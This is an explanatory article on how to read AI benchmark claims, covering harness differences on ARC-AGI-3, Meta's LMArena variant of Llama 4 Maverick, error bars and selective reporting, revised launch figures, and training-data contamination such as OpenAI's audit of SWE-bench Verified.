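The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* set Sol's new 38.3% against the 30.2% that Opus 5 had scored on the official leaderboard. That comparison changes the harness and the games along with the model, so it does not establish that Sol is better. The scores that people have compared with one another look like this when they are kept apart:

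| Model | Harness | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Semi-private | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Standard | Semi-private | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard | Semi-private | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | Semi-private | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Public | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's, with both settings | Public | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Strands Agents | 25 games, apparently the public ones | 99.95% |
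| Claude Opus 5 | NVIDIA's AVO | Public | 100% |

The report that an outside harness took Claude Opus 5 from about 30% to nearly 100% is based on the last two rows. Accounts differ on who built the harness because two groups each built one separately. The 99.95% comes from *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, a post by the makers of Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building AI agents. NVIDIA got 100% with AVO, an agent system it had first used to speed up software for its chips. TNW credited NVIDIA with the jump, which is right for the 100% but not for the 99.95%.

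NVIDIA says its result covers only the 25 public games. Strands Agents also counts 25 games, which matches only the public set. The official 30.2% comes from the semi-private games, so "from 30% to 100%" compares scores from two different tests. NVIDIA warns against attributing the difference to AVO, since the reasoning setting and the evaluation setup also changed.

ARC Prize keeps public games off its official leaderboard because the people who build a harness may have studied them. It released a program that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves, to show how little such a score can mean. It also hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tried them on the rest. One harness raised an older model's score, that of Claude Opus 4.6, from 0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another.

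Neither Strands Agents nor NVIDIA replayed human moves, and their results show that Opus 5 can clear these games with enough help. In the Strands harness, that help included tools for searching files and running programs, and Opus 5 wrote 734 scripts over the 25 games. Strands Agents calls this the same minimal harness that developers use every day. Its toolkit is general, but the code around it stores the game board in a file and specifies the format for the model's moves. The method comes from PRO-LONG, a research harness whose makers had worked with ARC Prize on testing ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG and attributes the results to the model and its tools together, because the people who set the human baseline could not write programs.

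### A common harness or the developer's own

ARC Prize originally planned to publish official scores only from a common setup. It wanted to test models as it tests people, who walk into its testing centre and play without preparation, so it promised to give every model the same instructions and no added tools. A common setup also prevents a company from winning by spending more time on its harness than its rivals did.

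OpenAI objected that its models are trained to work with their earlier reasoning, and that ChatGPT and its coding product Codex both keep that reasoning. A harness that discards it therefore tests a setup that users of those products never encounter. OpenAI also recommended that anyone comparing models rely on tests that use its settings. The recommendation is convenient for OpenAI, but its argument about training is good, because a minimal interface can still put one company's models at a disadvantage. The Decoder describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features Claude's interface already had.

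François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, largely accepted OpenAI's case. He would still forbid harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but he would allow general settings that every customer can use, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. He admitted that this creates "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings.

ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score because they measure different things. The standard harness shows which model performs best when all of them get the same bare interface. The Provider Adapter shows what a customer can get from a model by using the features its developer built. A buyer choosing between OpenAI and Anthropic needs Provider Adapter scores for both companies' models, but OpenAI's launch table included such a score only for OpenAI's.

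The size of the harness's effect is less clear outside puzzle games. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that on long tasks the harness often affects the score more than the choice between leading models. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another in the same harness. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points when it was moved from that harness to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product. For comparisons between models, Zhang and colleagues would accept either one harness for all models or a grid in which each model runs in several harnesses.

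Liu and Han point out that almost all such comparisons rest on a single run of each combination of model and harness. They tested seven models in three coding harnesses, then repeated runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harnesses changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning the same harness. No harness was best for every model, but some pairings showed large effects. The OpenCode harness trailed the others by 8 to 9 points with one Qwen model, whose answers were hitting a length limit, but led one of them by 14 points with a DeepSeek model.

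Other tests also give mixed results. On *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can organize scattered information, changing the harness moved the average score by less than a point, while the models differed by up to 27.2 points. *SciWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific work, found that no harness consistently helped or hurt the models it tested. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely different harnesses agree on the ranking of models. Values near 1 mean close agreement, and the estimate was 0.85 on one benchmark and 0.15 on another, though both were imprecise.

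The disagreement probably arises because mature coding products all give a model roughly what it needs, so swapping one for another changes little, whereas the ARC-AGI-3 standard harness did not provide something that OpenAI's models depend on. Liu and Han mention a similar case, in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. If that explanation is right, whether one of the models had to work without its memory or tools matters more than which well-known harness the tester picked.

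### Llama 4 Maverick

Even with the right harness, a tester can score a model that customers never receive. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and promoted its high ranking on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous chatbot answers. The ranked model was called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". A few days later, LMArena explained that this was a variant customized to please human voters and that Meta should have made this clearer (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

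LMArena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head results, tightened its rules and added the version that Meta had released, which ranked far lower. (Meta had also tried 27 private variants on the site before the launch, which is a problem of selective reporting.) The experimental variant's ranking was a real measurement, but people who downloaded Maverick could learn very little from it about the model they had.

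Outside testers also had trouble reproducing other scores Meta published for Llama 4, according to Briefly's *Yann LeCun*. Meta denied inflating them. Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks* reports that Meta executive Ahmad Al-Dahle attributed the gaps to differences between cloud services. This could well explain some of the gaps, since the same model can behave differently if a hosting company sets it up badly. But the LMArena ranking came from a different model, so differences between cloud services could not explain it.

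Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, contradicted the company as he was leaving. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that he told the Financial Times the results "were fudged a little bit" and the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun was about to start his own company and was critical of much else at Meta, so he is not a neutral witness. But his account fits what LMArena had already found on its own site. If he is right about the other benchmarks too, no single model produced all the scores in Meta's launch table.

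### When the harness is not disclosed

If a launch table does not name the harness, a reader can start by asking who ran each model. Google and Meta both publish notes on their methods, and Marie found that many of the rivals' scores in their September tables came from public leaderboards or the rivals' own announcements. OpenAI's table for Astra has the same three Claude scores on Humanity's Last Exam as Anthropic's table, which suggests that OpenAI copied them. Copying a published score is fine, but the new model may be run with the newest harness and the highest effort while its rivals' scores are older and come from a weaker setup.

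It also helps to look for scores others have published for the same model on the same test. If the benchmark's maker reports 62.7% and the developer reports 99.9%, their setups must differ, even if neither has described its own. When a post claims progress over an older model, it's worth checking whether both models used the same harness, because developers rarely rerun the older one.

The next step is to compare the size of the lead with the difference a harness could plausibly make. Four companies reported scores on the coding test DeepSWE in that same September week: 75.4% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, 74.1% for Astra, 73.7% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 67.4% for Claude Fable 5.1. The top three are within 2 points of one another. In Liu and Han's experiments, most differences between coding harnesses were within 5 points, so the order of those three means very little unless we know which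 harness produced each score.

A sceptic with enough money can try to repeat the test on the public games, using either ARC Prize's harness, which *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)* explains how to run, or the code Strands Agents has published. A customer can also ask the developer which settings reproduce the published score and what they cost per task. Astra scored 99.9% with retained reasoning and compaction at high effort, which cost about $342 a game.

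## Allowing for chance and selective reporting

Repeating a test with the same model, harness and settings will often give a slightly different score, and a new set of equally hard questions would change it again. Launch tables seldom show this uncertainty, but readers can estimate it from the score and the number of questions.

### The error bar on one score

When each answer is either right or wrong, the standard error of a score is

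standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the share of right answers and n is the number of questions. It is roughly how far the score is likely to be from what the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions. For a model that gets 85% on 198 questions, the standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 198), or about 2.5 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives the usual 95% confidence interval, which here runs from about 80% to 90%.

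The hardest subset of GPQA has 198 questions. Astra scored 96.0% on it and Sol scored 94.6%, a difference of about three questions. The standard errors are 1.4 and 1.6 points, so the gap is very weak evidence that Astra is better at science.

The formula assumes that the questions are independent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, points out that reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, so a model that misunderstands the passage loses several points at once. Allowing for this raised the standard error on one such test, DROP, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. The problem seems to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Messing, which found that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

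### Two models, one exam

Suppose one model gets 50% on this year's exam and another got 60% on last year's. The second may be better, or last year's exam may have been easier. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) uses this example to explain why testers should give both models the same questions and compare their results on each question, which is called a paired comparison.

Suppose model A gets 170 questions right on a 200-question test and model B gets 180. If we look only at the totals, the standard error of the gap is √(SE_A² + SE_B²), or 3.3 points, so a 5-point lead could easily be luck. But B may have correctly answered every question that A did, plus ten more. The models then disagree on ten questions and B wins all ten, which would happen about once in a thousand times if each were a coin toss. B could also have reached the same total by gaining 30 questions and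 losing 20, which is much less convincing.

The paired formula takes account of this by using the difference between the two models' marks on each question:

standard error of the gap = √(variance of the differences ÷ n)

It gives 1.5 points in the first case and 3.5 in the second. Models tend to find the same questions hard, so pairing usually helps. For two models scoring around 50% on HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, Wang calculates that a lead must be about 11 points to be significant at the usual 5% level without pairing, and 8 points with it. If testers also average many answers to each question, a lead of 2 to 4 points can be enough.

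Companies rarely publish question-by-question results, so outsiders usually can't do the paired calculation. They can instead use Wang's rule of thumb, which is based on comparisons of many pairs of models. When each model answers each question once, the paired standard error is usually close to the ordinary standard error of one model's score. If models score around 85% on 198 questions, a lead therefore needs to be about 5 points before it is unlikely to be due to chance.

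A claimed lead needs stronger evidence when a table has many models. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) warns about testing every pair separately. Ten models make 45 pairs, so even if all ten were equally good, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would find about two "significant" leads on average.

### Running the test again

Repeating a test removes only some of the uncertainty. Imagine 100 true-or-false questions on which one model always gets 50 right and another always gets 52. Rerunning the test would give the same scores, but another hundred questions could easily reverse the order. Wang calls this data noise and separates it from prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question. More runs reduce only prediction noise, so testers have to add questions to reduce data noise.

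Prediction noise can be large for agents, which take many steps to finish a task. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (*On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, 2026) ran three models in two harnesses at two settings of randomness, repeating each combination ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The gap between the best and worst of ten identical runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. Runs differed even at the lower setting, temperature 0, where a model should always choose its most likely next word. Small rounding differences and the way servers group requests caused this variation.

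A tiny difference between two runs can lead to different outcomes. In one pair of runs, a model's reasoning was identical for the first 93 tokens (words or pieces of words) and then differed slightly in phrasing. The model went on to search a single file and put its fix in the wrong place in one run, while in the other it searched the whole folder and solved the task.

Results on other benchmarks also vary between runs. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a test of web development, 11.5% of tasks switched between pass and fail across two runs at temperature 0. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an office workflow in one run and 0.10 in another. These swings partly cancel out over hundreds of tasks, but small improvements still take many runs to confirm. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with typical variation, testers need about nine runs of each agent to have an 80% chance of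 detecting a 2-point improvement, and 36 runs for a 1-point improvement.

### One attempt, several attempts or a vote

Testers can also raise a model's score by having it answer each question several times. Pass@1 is the chance that a model succeeds on a single attempt, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. With majority voting, the tester grades only the model's most common answer.

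Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering each yes-or-no question correctly, and it answers each one five times. Its pass@1 is 60%, its majority-vote score is 68% and its pass@5 is 99%. The pass@5 score is nearly worthless here, since random guessing would score 97%. Pass@k is more informative when the answer is hard to guess and the user can recognize a right one, as when a programmer has tests that show whether a repair works. Majority voting doesn't require the user to recognize a right answer, but it lowers the score of a model that is usually wrong, for example from 40% to 32%.

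To estimate pass@k, testers usually run a task more than k times. If a model solves a task in c of m runs, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) ÷ C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For a task solved in 3 of 10 runs, there are 252 ways to pick five runs and 21 of them contain no success, so pass@5 is 92%.

Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview, a coding model, solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt and 52.9% within five attempts, but only 15.5% on all five. A launch table that compared one model's success rate within five attempts with a rival's on a single attempt could show an 18.5-point lead even if both models were DeepSWE-preview.

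### What a top average can hide

A lead can also depend on a few unusual tasks. Oh (2026), in *Position*, examined this on ten public leaderboards, covering language models, speech recognition, video generation and other fields. Taking up to 20 top models from each, Oh compared more than 1,000 pairs and asked three things about the model with the better average:

- Did it win on more than 60% of the tasks?
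- Was its lead more than a fifth of the typical variation in the gap from task to task?
- Would it keep its lead unless someone removed more than a fifth of the tasks?

Between 39% and 75% of pairs failed at least one test, depending on the leaderboard. The two language-model benchmarks had relatively low failure rates, 39% on MMLU and 44% on LiveBench. On MMLU, the problem was worst among the top ten models, where companies are most likely to claim the "state of the art".

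The third test is harsh because it removes the tasks that favour the leader most. The first test is easier to defend. In 34% of the pairs on MMLU and 39% on LiveBench, the model with the better average won on at most 60% of the tasks. Oh accepts that averages help people find good models. These failures show only that "best" was too broad a word for what the leaderboard measured, and the leader may still be better on average.

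### Picking the best result

So far the errors have been as likely to lower a score as to raise it. That changes when a company tests several variants and publishes the highest score. Every score combines the model's ability with some luck, and the highest one probably had good luck. If N variants are equally good and their errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the best score will on average be too high by these amounts:

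| Variants tested | Excess in standard deviations of error | Excess if the standard deviation is 1.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 | 1.7 points |
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.3 points |
| 27 | 2.0 | 3.0 points |

The last column uses the typical run-to-run variation that Bjarnason and colleagues found. When all variants answer the same questions, run-to-run variation is a better guide to this gain than the full standard error, because an easy set of questions raises every variant's score. A company can remove the bias by choosing its variant first and then publishing that variant's score from a fresh test.

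Reporting Astra's best score across effort settings, as OpenAI did, has a similar effect. But some settings really are better than others, so only part of the gain is luck.

### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) accused Chatbot Arena, the voting site behind LMArena's rankings, of letting a few companies choose their best results in private. The research team included people from Cohere, which had its own models on the site. They studied about 2 million votes covering 243 models from 42 providers. To find unreleased models, they also collected conversations between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta, just before the launch of Llama 4, and 10 to Google. These counts are approximate because models can be wrong about who made them.

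The Arena turns votes into ratings, and a model with a 50-point lead wins about 57% of the time. In a simulation, testing 20 variants of differing quality and keeping the best raised the expected score by about 50 points. The team also entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them.

The paper also found that companies had unequal access to data from the site. It estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. Some models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's votes, while the highest rate for the small company Reka was 3.3%. The team also trained a small model with and without Arena conversations. Including them raised its win rate against another model from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a fixed test of 500 Arena prompts,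 but did not improve its score on MMLU.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed much of this. It said any provider could test as many variants as the site had room for, and that LMArena had helped Cohere test nine. It pointed out that an AI judge, not human voters, grades ArenaHard. It also noted correctly that the identical copies' scores had overlapping confidence intervals. But a company that kept the higher score would still have gained four places by luck.

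The biggest disagreement was about the simulation, which in an earlier version gave a gain of 100 points. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the Arena's side, objected that the result depended on how much the simulated variants differed, which the paper's authors had chosen. It also argued that benchmarks are meant to identify better variants, and that only the part of the gain that comes from luck is a bias.

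This objection is largely right. With 3,000 votes, the standard error of an Arena score is about 6.3 points, so the best of 27 equally good variants would score about 13 points too high by chance. For 50 such variants, LMArena estimated the gain at about 11 points and *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimated it at about 18. The paper used an approximation that overestimates the gain, and the exact calculation gives 14. Most of the simulated 50 points must therefore come from real differences between variants. Those differences don't help customers if the company releases a different model, as Meta did with Llama 4 Maverick, or if the chosen variant is better only at pleasing Arena voters.

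LMArena also denied having an unstated policy. In March 2024, LMSYS (2024), which then ran the site, published rules that did describe private tests of unreleased models, but the sentence allowing multiple variants appears only in a later revision of LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*. A small developer reading the original rules could easily have missed that option.

The site, now called Arena, has since changed its rules. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a score from private testing remains "preliminary" until enough people have voted after the release. If a company wants a score listed before release, it must confirm in writing that it will release the same model. Arena also publishes a list of retired models and a log of changes to its methods, the *Leaderboard Changelog*. For example, the log records that in July 2026 Arena recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores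 on several leaderboards using only votes from July 1 onward.

Fresh votes correct for most of the luck. *The Leaderboard Illusion* also recommended a cap on private variants and permanent publication of every variant's score. Arena has adopted neither, so a reader still cannot tell how many variants a company tried.

### The Astra figures that moved

OpenAI's figures for Astra changed in public. The company posted its announcement shortly after 2 p.m. on September 3, took it down, and put it back later that afternoon with different numbers. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page for Fortune:

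| Figure | First version | Revised version | By the evening of September 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | Back to 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | Back to 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | Back to 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's own ExploitBench set | 5.5% | 11.5% | OpenAI considering a return to 5.5% |
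| Astra, coding | 57.7% | 57.9% | No further change reported |
| Claude Fable 5.1, HealthBench Professional | 56.6% | 58.1% | No further change reported |
| Claude Opus 5, HealthBench Professional | 54.5% | 56.4% | No further change reported |

OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version, harness and run, and that it had made fixes so the figures were its best estimates. It said it took the page down for reasons unrelated to the scores. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy were more suspicious, saying that companies can quickly rerun tests under different conditions to get better numbers for their marketing. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, was not surprised by the changes, because model versions and test settings often shift in the last days before a launch. He would still like companies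 to report what changed.

The changes are too mixed to show that OpenAI was simply pushing Astra's numbers up. Several changes helped Anthropic's models or OpenAI's own older one, and the largest improvement for Astra, in its hallucination rate, did not last. The Claude figures may also have changed only because OpenAI switched to a different published source.

But the changes could affect a reader's conclusion. The FrontierMath percentages all match whole numbers of problems out of 41, which suggests that Fable 5.1's score went from 36 problems to 32 and then to 34. Astra's stayed at 97.6%, or 40 problems. By the unpaired formula, Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 was about 1.7 standard errors in the first version, 2.8 in the second and 2.3 in the third. The first is below the usual threshold of 1.96 and the other two are above it, though the formula is only rough for such a small test and a score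 so close to 100%.

Nobody outside OpenAI can do the same calculation for the hallucination rate. Reuel and Hardy complained that Astra's system card does not give the number of test items. With 100 items, the standard error of a 4.2% rate would be 2 points, and a fall to 2% could easily be chance. With 1,000 items, the standard error would be about 0.6 points, and chance would be an unlikely explanation for the same fall.

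## Testing whether the model had seen the answers

A lead can be too large for chance to explain and still be misleading, because the model may have seen the questions or answers in training. Developers train language models on huge amounts of web pages, books and code, and most benchmarks are on the web too. This contamination is often accidental. A developer may not know about it, or may know but be unable to work out how many points it added to the score.

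### How the answers get into training data

Test answers get into training data most directly when someone posts a benchmark's questions and answers online and the software that collects training pages picks them up. A model can also learn the answers from discussions, without being trained on the benchmark itself. For example, the bug reports in SWE-bench come from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Training data from GitHub may include the bug report, the programmers' debate about it, the fix and the release notes.

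Reworded copies of test questions are harder to notice than exact copies. Developers train partly on text that other AI models wrote, and some of it may restate a question with new names and numbers. Developers can also train on material that closely resembles a benchmark, such as its official practice questions or new problems in the same format.

Keeping a test secret stops only the first of these routes. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) gives the example of a private genetics test written from published case reports. The test never leaked, but a model that has read the reports can remember the answers. Secrecy also fails if a question asks the model to predict something that happened before its training ended, or if a new question follows a very familiar template. The paper also counts answers that a model finds during the test, which is really a form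 of cheating. Two coders checked 41 documents for the paper that reported or discussed test results, and found none that addressed all of these routes. The coders often disagreed, so the finer statistics from that check are shaky.

### Memorized answers and narrow skill

Language models can have the same two problems as students preparing for an exam. A student who memorizes last year's answer sheet will do well on last year's exam and badly on this year's. One who spends months on past papers may do well on both but still know little more about the subject.

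In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained the model Olmo 3 on half of the questions in MuSR, a reasoning test. Its accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves, whether it trained on exact copies or reworded versions. Memorizing answers alone would have raised accuracy only on the half it trained on. Its score on TrueDetective, a related test, stayed flat, so the model had apparently learned to do MuSR questions without getting better at reasoning in general.

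The last step is the weakest, because Olmo 3 got only 28% on TrueDetective and random guessing would get about 24%. The test may have been too hard to show an improvement. But Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 training items are equivalent to a test question, and in a further experiment, even that proportion of equivalent items raised scores on unseen MuSR questions by 10 to 11 points.

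They also searched a sample of Olmo 3's real training data. They found an equivalent for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a set from the programming contest site CodeForces. Some MBPP overlap is expected, because any large collection of code will include common tasks such as flattening a nested list, which is one of the exercises. Learning from such examples is ordinary and doesn't undermine a claim that the model can write simple Python functions. The overlap becomes a problem when someone cites the score as evidence that the model can solve unfamiliar problems.

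### Searching the training data

Developers usually check for text overlap by searching the training data for long runs of words that also appear in the test. *L20-Edu-135M* (2026), a report on a very small language model, describes a typical version. The filter rejected a training example if it shared a run of 13 words or word pieces with a test question and the two texts were similar enough overall. At the final stage it removed 23 examples, 11 of them linked to a science test called ARC-Challenge. The report warns that this is "not a proof of zero contamination".

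Outsiders can rarely run this check because they don't have the training data. It also misses reworded questions. Spiesberger and colleagues tried several developers' published filters on the equivalent questions they had found. For CodeForces, the best filter removed 6.5% of them, and all the filters together removed 10.9%. For MBPP, all the filters together removed 0.6%. A clean overlap check in a system card therefore rules out little beyond word-for-word copies.

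Benchmark makers can also put a marker string, often called a canary, in their files. It is a long random code that appears nowhere else, so developers can remove any page that contains it from their training data. If a model can reproduce the code, it has almost certainly trained on one of those pages. The method depends on developers filtering strictly, and it fails when a page lacks the marker, such as a forum post that copies only the question or a GitHub discussion that predates the benchmark.

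### Questioning the model

A tester who can't see the training data can give the model part of a test item and ask it to complete the rest. A model that produces the exact wording of an obscure bug fix has probably seen it. This check needs only ordinary access to the model and a copy of the answers. It misses models that learned from an answer but can't recite it, and models that refuse to recite anything.

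Such a test can also raise false alarms, because some answers are easy to guess. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a study by Liang and colleagues in which models recalled file paths from their training data up to 76% of the time. The models also managed up to 53% on outside files, so only the difference is evidence of memory. *Cross-Context Verification* proposes asking for a solution in several separate sessions, on the theory that a remembered answer will stay the same while a reasoned one will vary. This theory seems least reliable for easy bugs, where there may be only one sensible fix.

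Likelihood tests use the probabilities that a language model assigns to each possible next word. Text from the training data usually gets higher probabilities than new text. A tester can compare a question's original wording with a paraphrase, and if the model gives the original a much higher probability, the question was probably in its training data. Most commercial services hide these probabilities, so outsiders can rarely run the test on the leading models. Stock phrases can also get high probabilities when the question wasn't in the training data, and a model trained on a reworded copy may not give the original wording a higher probability.

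### Comparing scores on old and new questions

Every model has a training cutoff, the date on which its training data ends. It can't have trained on a task first published after that date, so a tester can compare its scores on older and newer tasks.

Suppose a model solves 160 of 200 tasks (80%) from before its cutoff and 60 of 100 (60%) from after it. The standard error of the gap is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 200 + 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100), which is 5.7 points. The 20-point gap is 3.5 standard errors, so it is unlikely to have arisen by chance.

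But the newer tasks may be harder. The tester can check this with an older model whose training ended before any of the 300 tasks appeared. Say it solves 100 of the 200 older tasks (50%) and 42 of the 100 newer ones (42%). It can't have seen any of them, so its 8-point drop suggests that the newer tasks are harder. That leaves 12 points that contamination could explain. This estimate depends on four scores instead of two, and its standard error is about 8.3 points if we treat the models' results as independent. The remaining gap is only 1.4 standard errors, which is too small to show contamination.

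Astra's much lower score on OpenAI's newer set of browser flaws is hard to interpret for the same reason.

Instead of waiting for new tasks, testers can write twins of old questions, changing the details but trying to keep the difficulty the same. Anthropic did this for CharXiv, a test about scientific charts, after finding most of the test's questions and answers in its training data. According to online notes on its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, also titled *Benchmark Contamination*, it altered 100 items and gave both versions to three companies' models. All three scored higher on the altered items, so memorization probably added little to the original scores, although the altered items may have been slightly easier. Anthropic could not write equivalent twins for MMMU-Pro, another test with images, and left that score out.

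Twin tests expose memorized answers well but narrow skill poorly. Olmo 3 would have passed one on MuSR because its improvement carried over to unseen questions.

A held-out test includes comparable secret questions from the start. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) describes 100 programming tasks written by working engineers, 24 public and 76 secret. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% on the full set and GPT-6 Astra scored 63.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant. If later models improve much faster on the public tasks than on the secret ones, contamination would be the likely explanation. The drawback is that outsiders can't check the secret questions for errors and must trust whoever holds them. Such errors mattered a great deal on the best-known coding benchmark.

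### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

In SWE-bench, a model gets a bug report and the project's code from before the fix. One set of hidden tests then checks whether the model fixed the bug, and another checks whether it broke anything else. The original 2023 version had many bad tasks, so in 2024 OpenAI had software developers review 1,699 of them, with three people on each task. OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, and nearly every major launch included a score on it.

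By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were the cause. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) describes OpenAI's audit of the 138 tasks, 27.6% of the set, that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team rechecked every problem they flagged.

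They found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of the 138:

- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct fixes over details of how the programmer wrote them. One task's tests looked for a function named "get_annotation", but the bug report never mentioned that name.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things the task hadn't asked for. One bug report described a single fault in a mathematics library, while the tests covered three.
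- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous flaws.

The 59.4% is a share of the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, though people often misread it as a share of the whole benchmark. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that it comes to about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500. OpenAI didn't audit the other 362, which o3 solved consistently. Their tests must therefore accept at least some answers, but they could be too lenient, and an audit of failures would not find that. Epoch AI had earlier put the error rate at 5 to 10%, and its *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

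OpenAI also found contamination. Its GPT-5.2 model had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one task, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the bug report did not specify. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that the Django web framework added this setting around version 4.1.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 had the answers and could use up to 15 turns to elicit details. Given a short phrase from one bug report, GPT-5.2 produced the original fix. Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash gave details of both the bug report and the fix from only a task's ID number.

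The model asking the questions had the answers and could have revealed them, so OpenAI had a second model check the strongest cases for hints and then reviewed its published examples by hand. The examples are convincing evidence that all three models trained on some of this material. But OpenAI didn't publish a count, so a reader can't tell whether each model remembered five tasks or three hundred. A model that remembered a fix might also have been able to solve the task without it.

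*BenchChecker* (2026) shows roughly how much contamination affects scores. Removing the tasks it identified as contaminated lowered the scores of the top ten systems on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11.8% of their original value, which would take a score of 80% to about 71%. The drop was largest on the hardest bugs. On those that would take a person one to four hours, every system in the top ten lost more than 20%.

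OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and asked other developers to do the same. It recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro.

### What a score of 93.9% implies

Six weeks later, Anthropic published its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified. If OpenAI's 82 flawed tasks were impossible, no model could honestly have scored above 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. Even if Mythos Preview solved every other task, it must have passed about 51 of the 82.

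Passing a flawed test doesn't show that the model remembered the answer or that OpenAI's audit was wrong, because a flawed test can still accept some correct answers. OpenAI described the tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", and its sample included tasks that o3 had solved some of the time. If a test requires the name "get_annotation", a model can pass by happening to choose that name, as a strong programmer who has studied the surrounding code might well do. A model that fixes related faults without being asked can pass a test that covers more than the task asked for. A model could also pass either kind of test by remembering the original fix.

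Anthropic tried to measure that last possibility by having Claude compare each of the model's fixes with the original and estimate the probability that the model had memorized it, based on signs such as identical comments. Anthropic then removed the suspicious fixes, using increasingly strict cutoffs. *Claude Mythos Preview*, from the same set of online notes, reports that the gains remained at every cutoff. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had scored 80.8%.

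This is good evidence that Mythos Preview was the better programmer, and its gains on other coding tests support this. It is weaker evidence about the 93.9% score itself, because a filter that looks for copied code could easily miss a model that remembers one name and writes everything else from scratch, as GPT-5.2 seems to have done with "edit_only". The score shows that at most about 6% of the tasks are truly unsolvable, but not that the model could fix 94% of bugs in a project it had never seen.

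The benchmark's creators were less concerned. In April, in a Hacker News discussion titled *SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, one of them called it saturated at 93.9% and congratulated Anthropic. He said models below that level still had room to improve, all benchmarks wear out eventually, and his team had already built replacements. In June, Press (2026), a co-creator, rejected the argument that public data makes such benchmarks invalid, writing that early models scored close to 0% and so had not memorized the answers.

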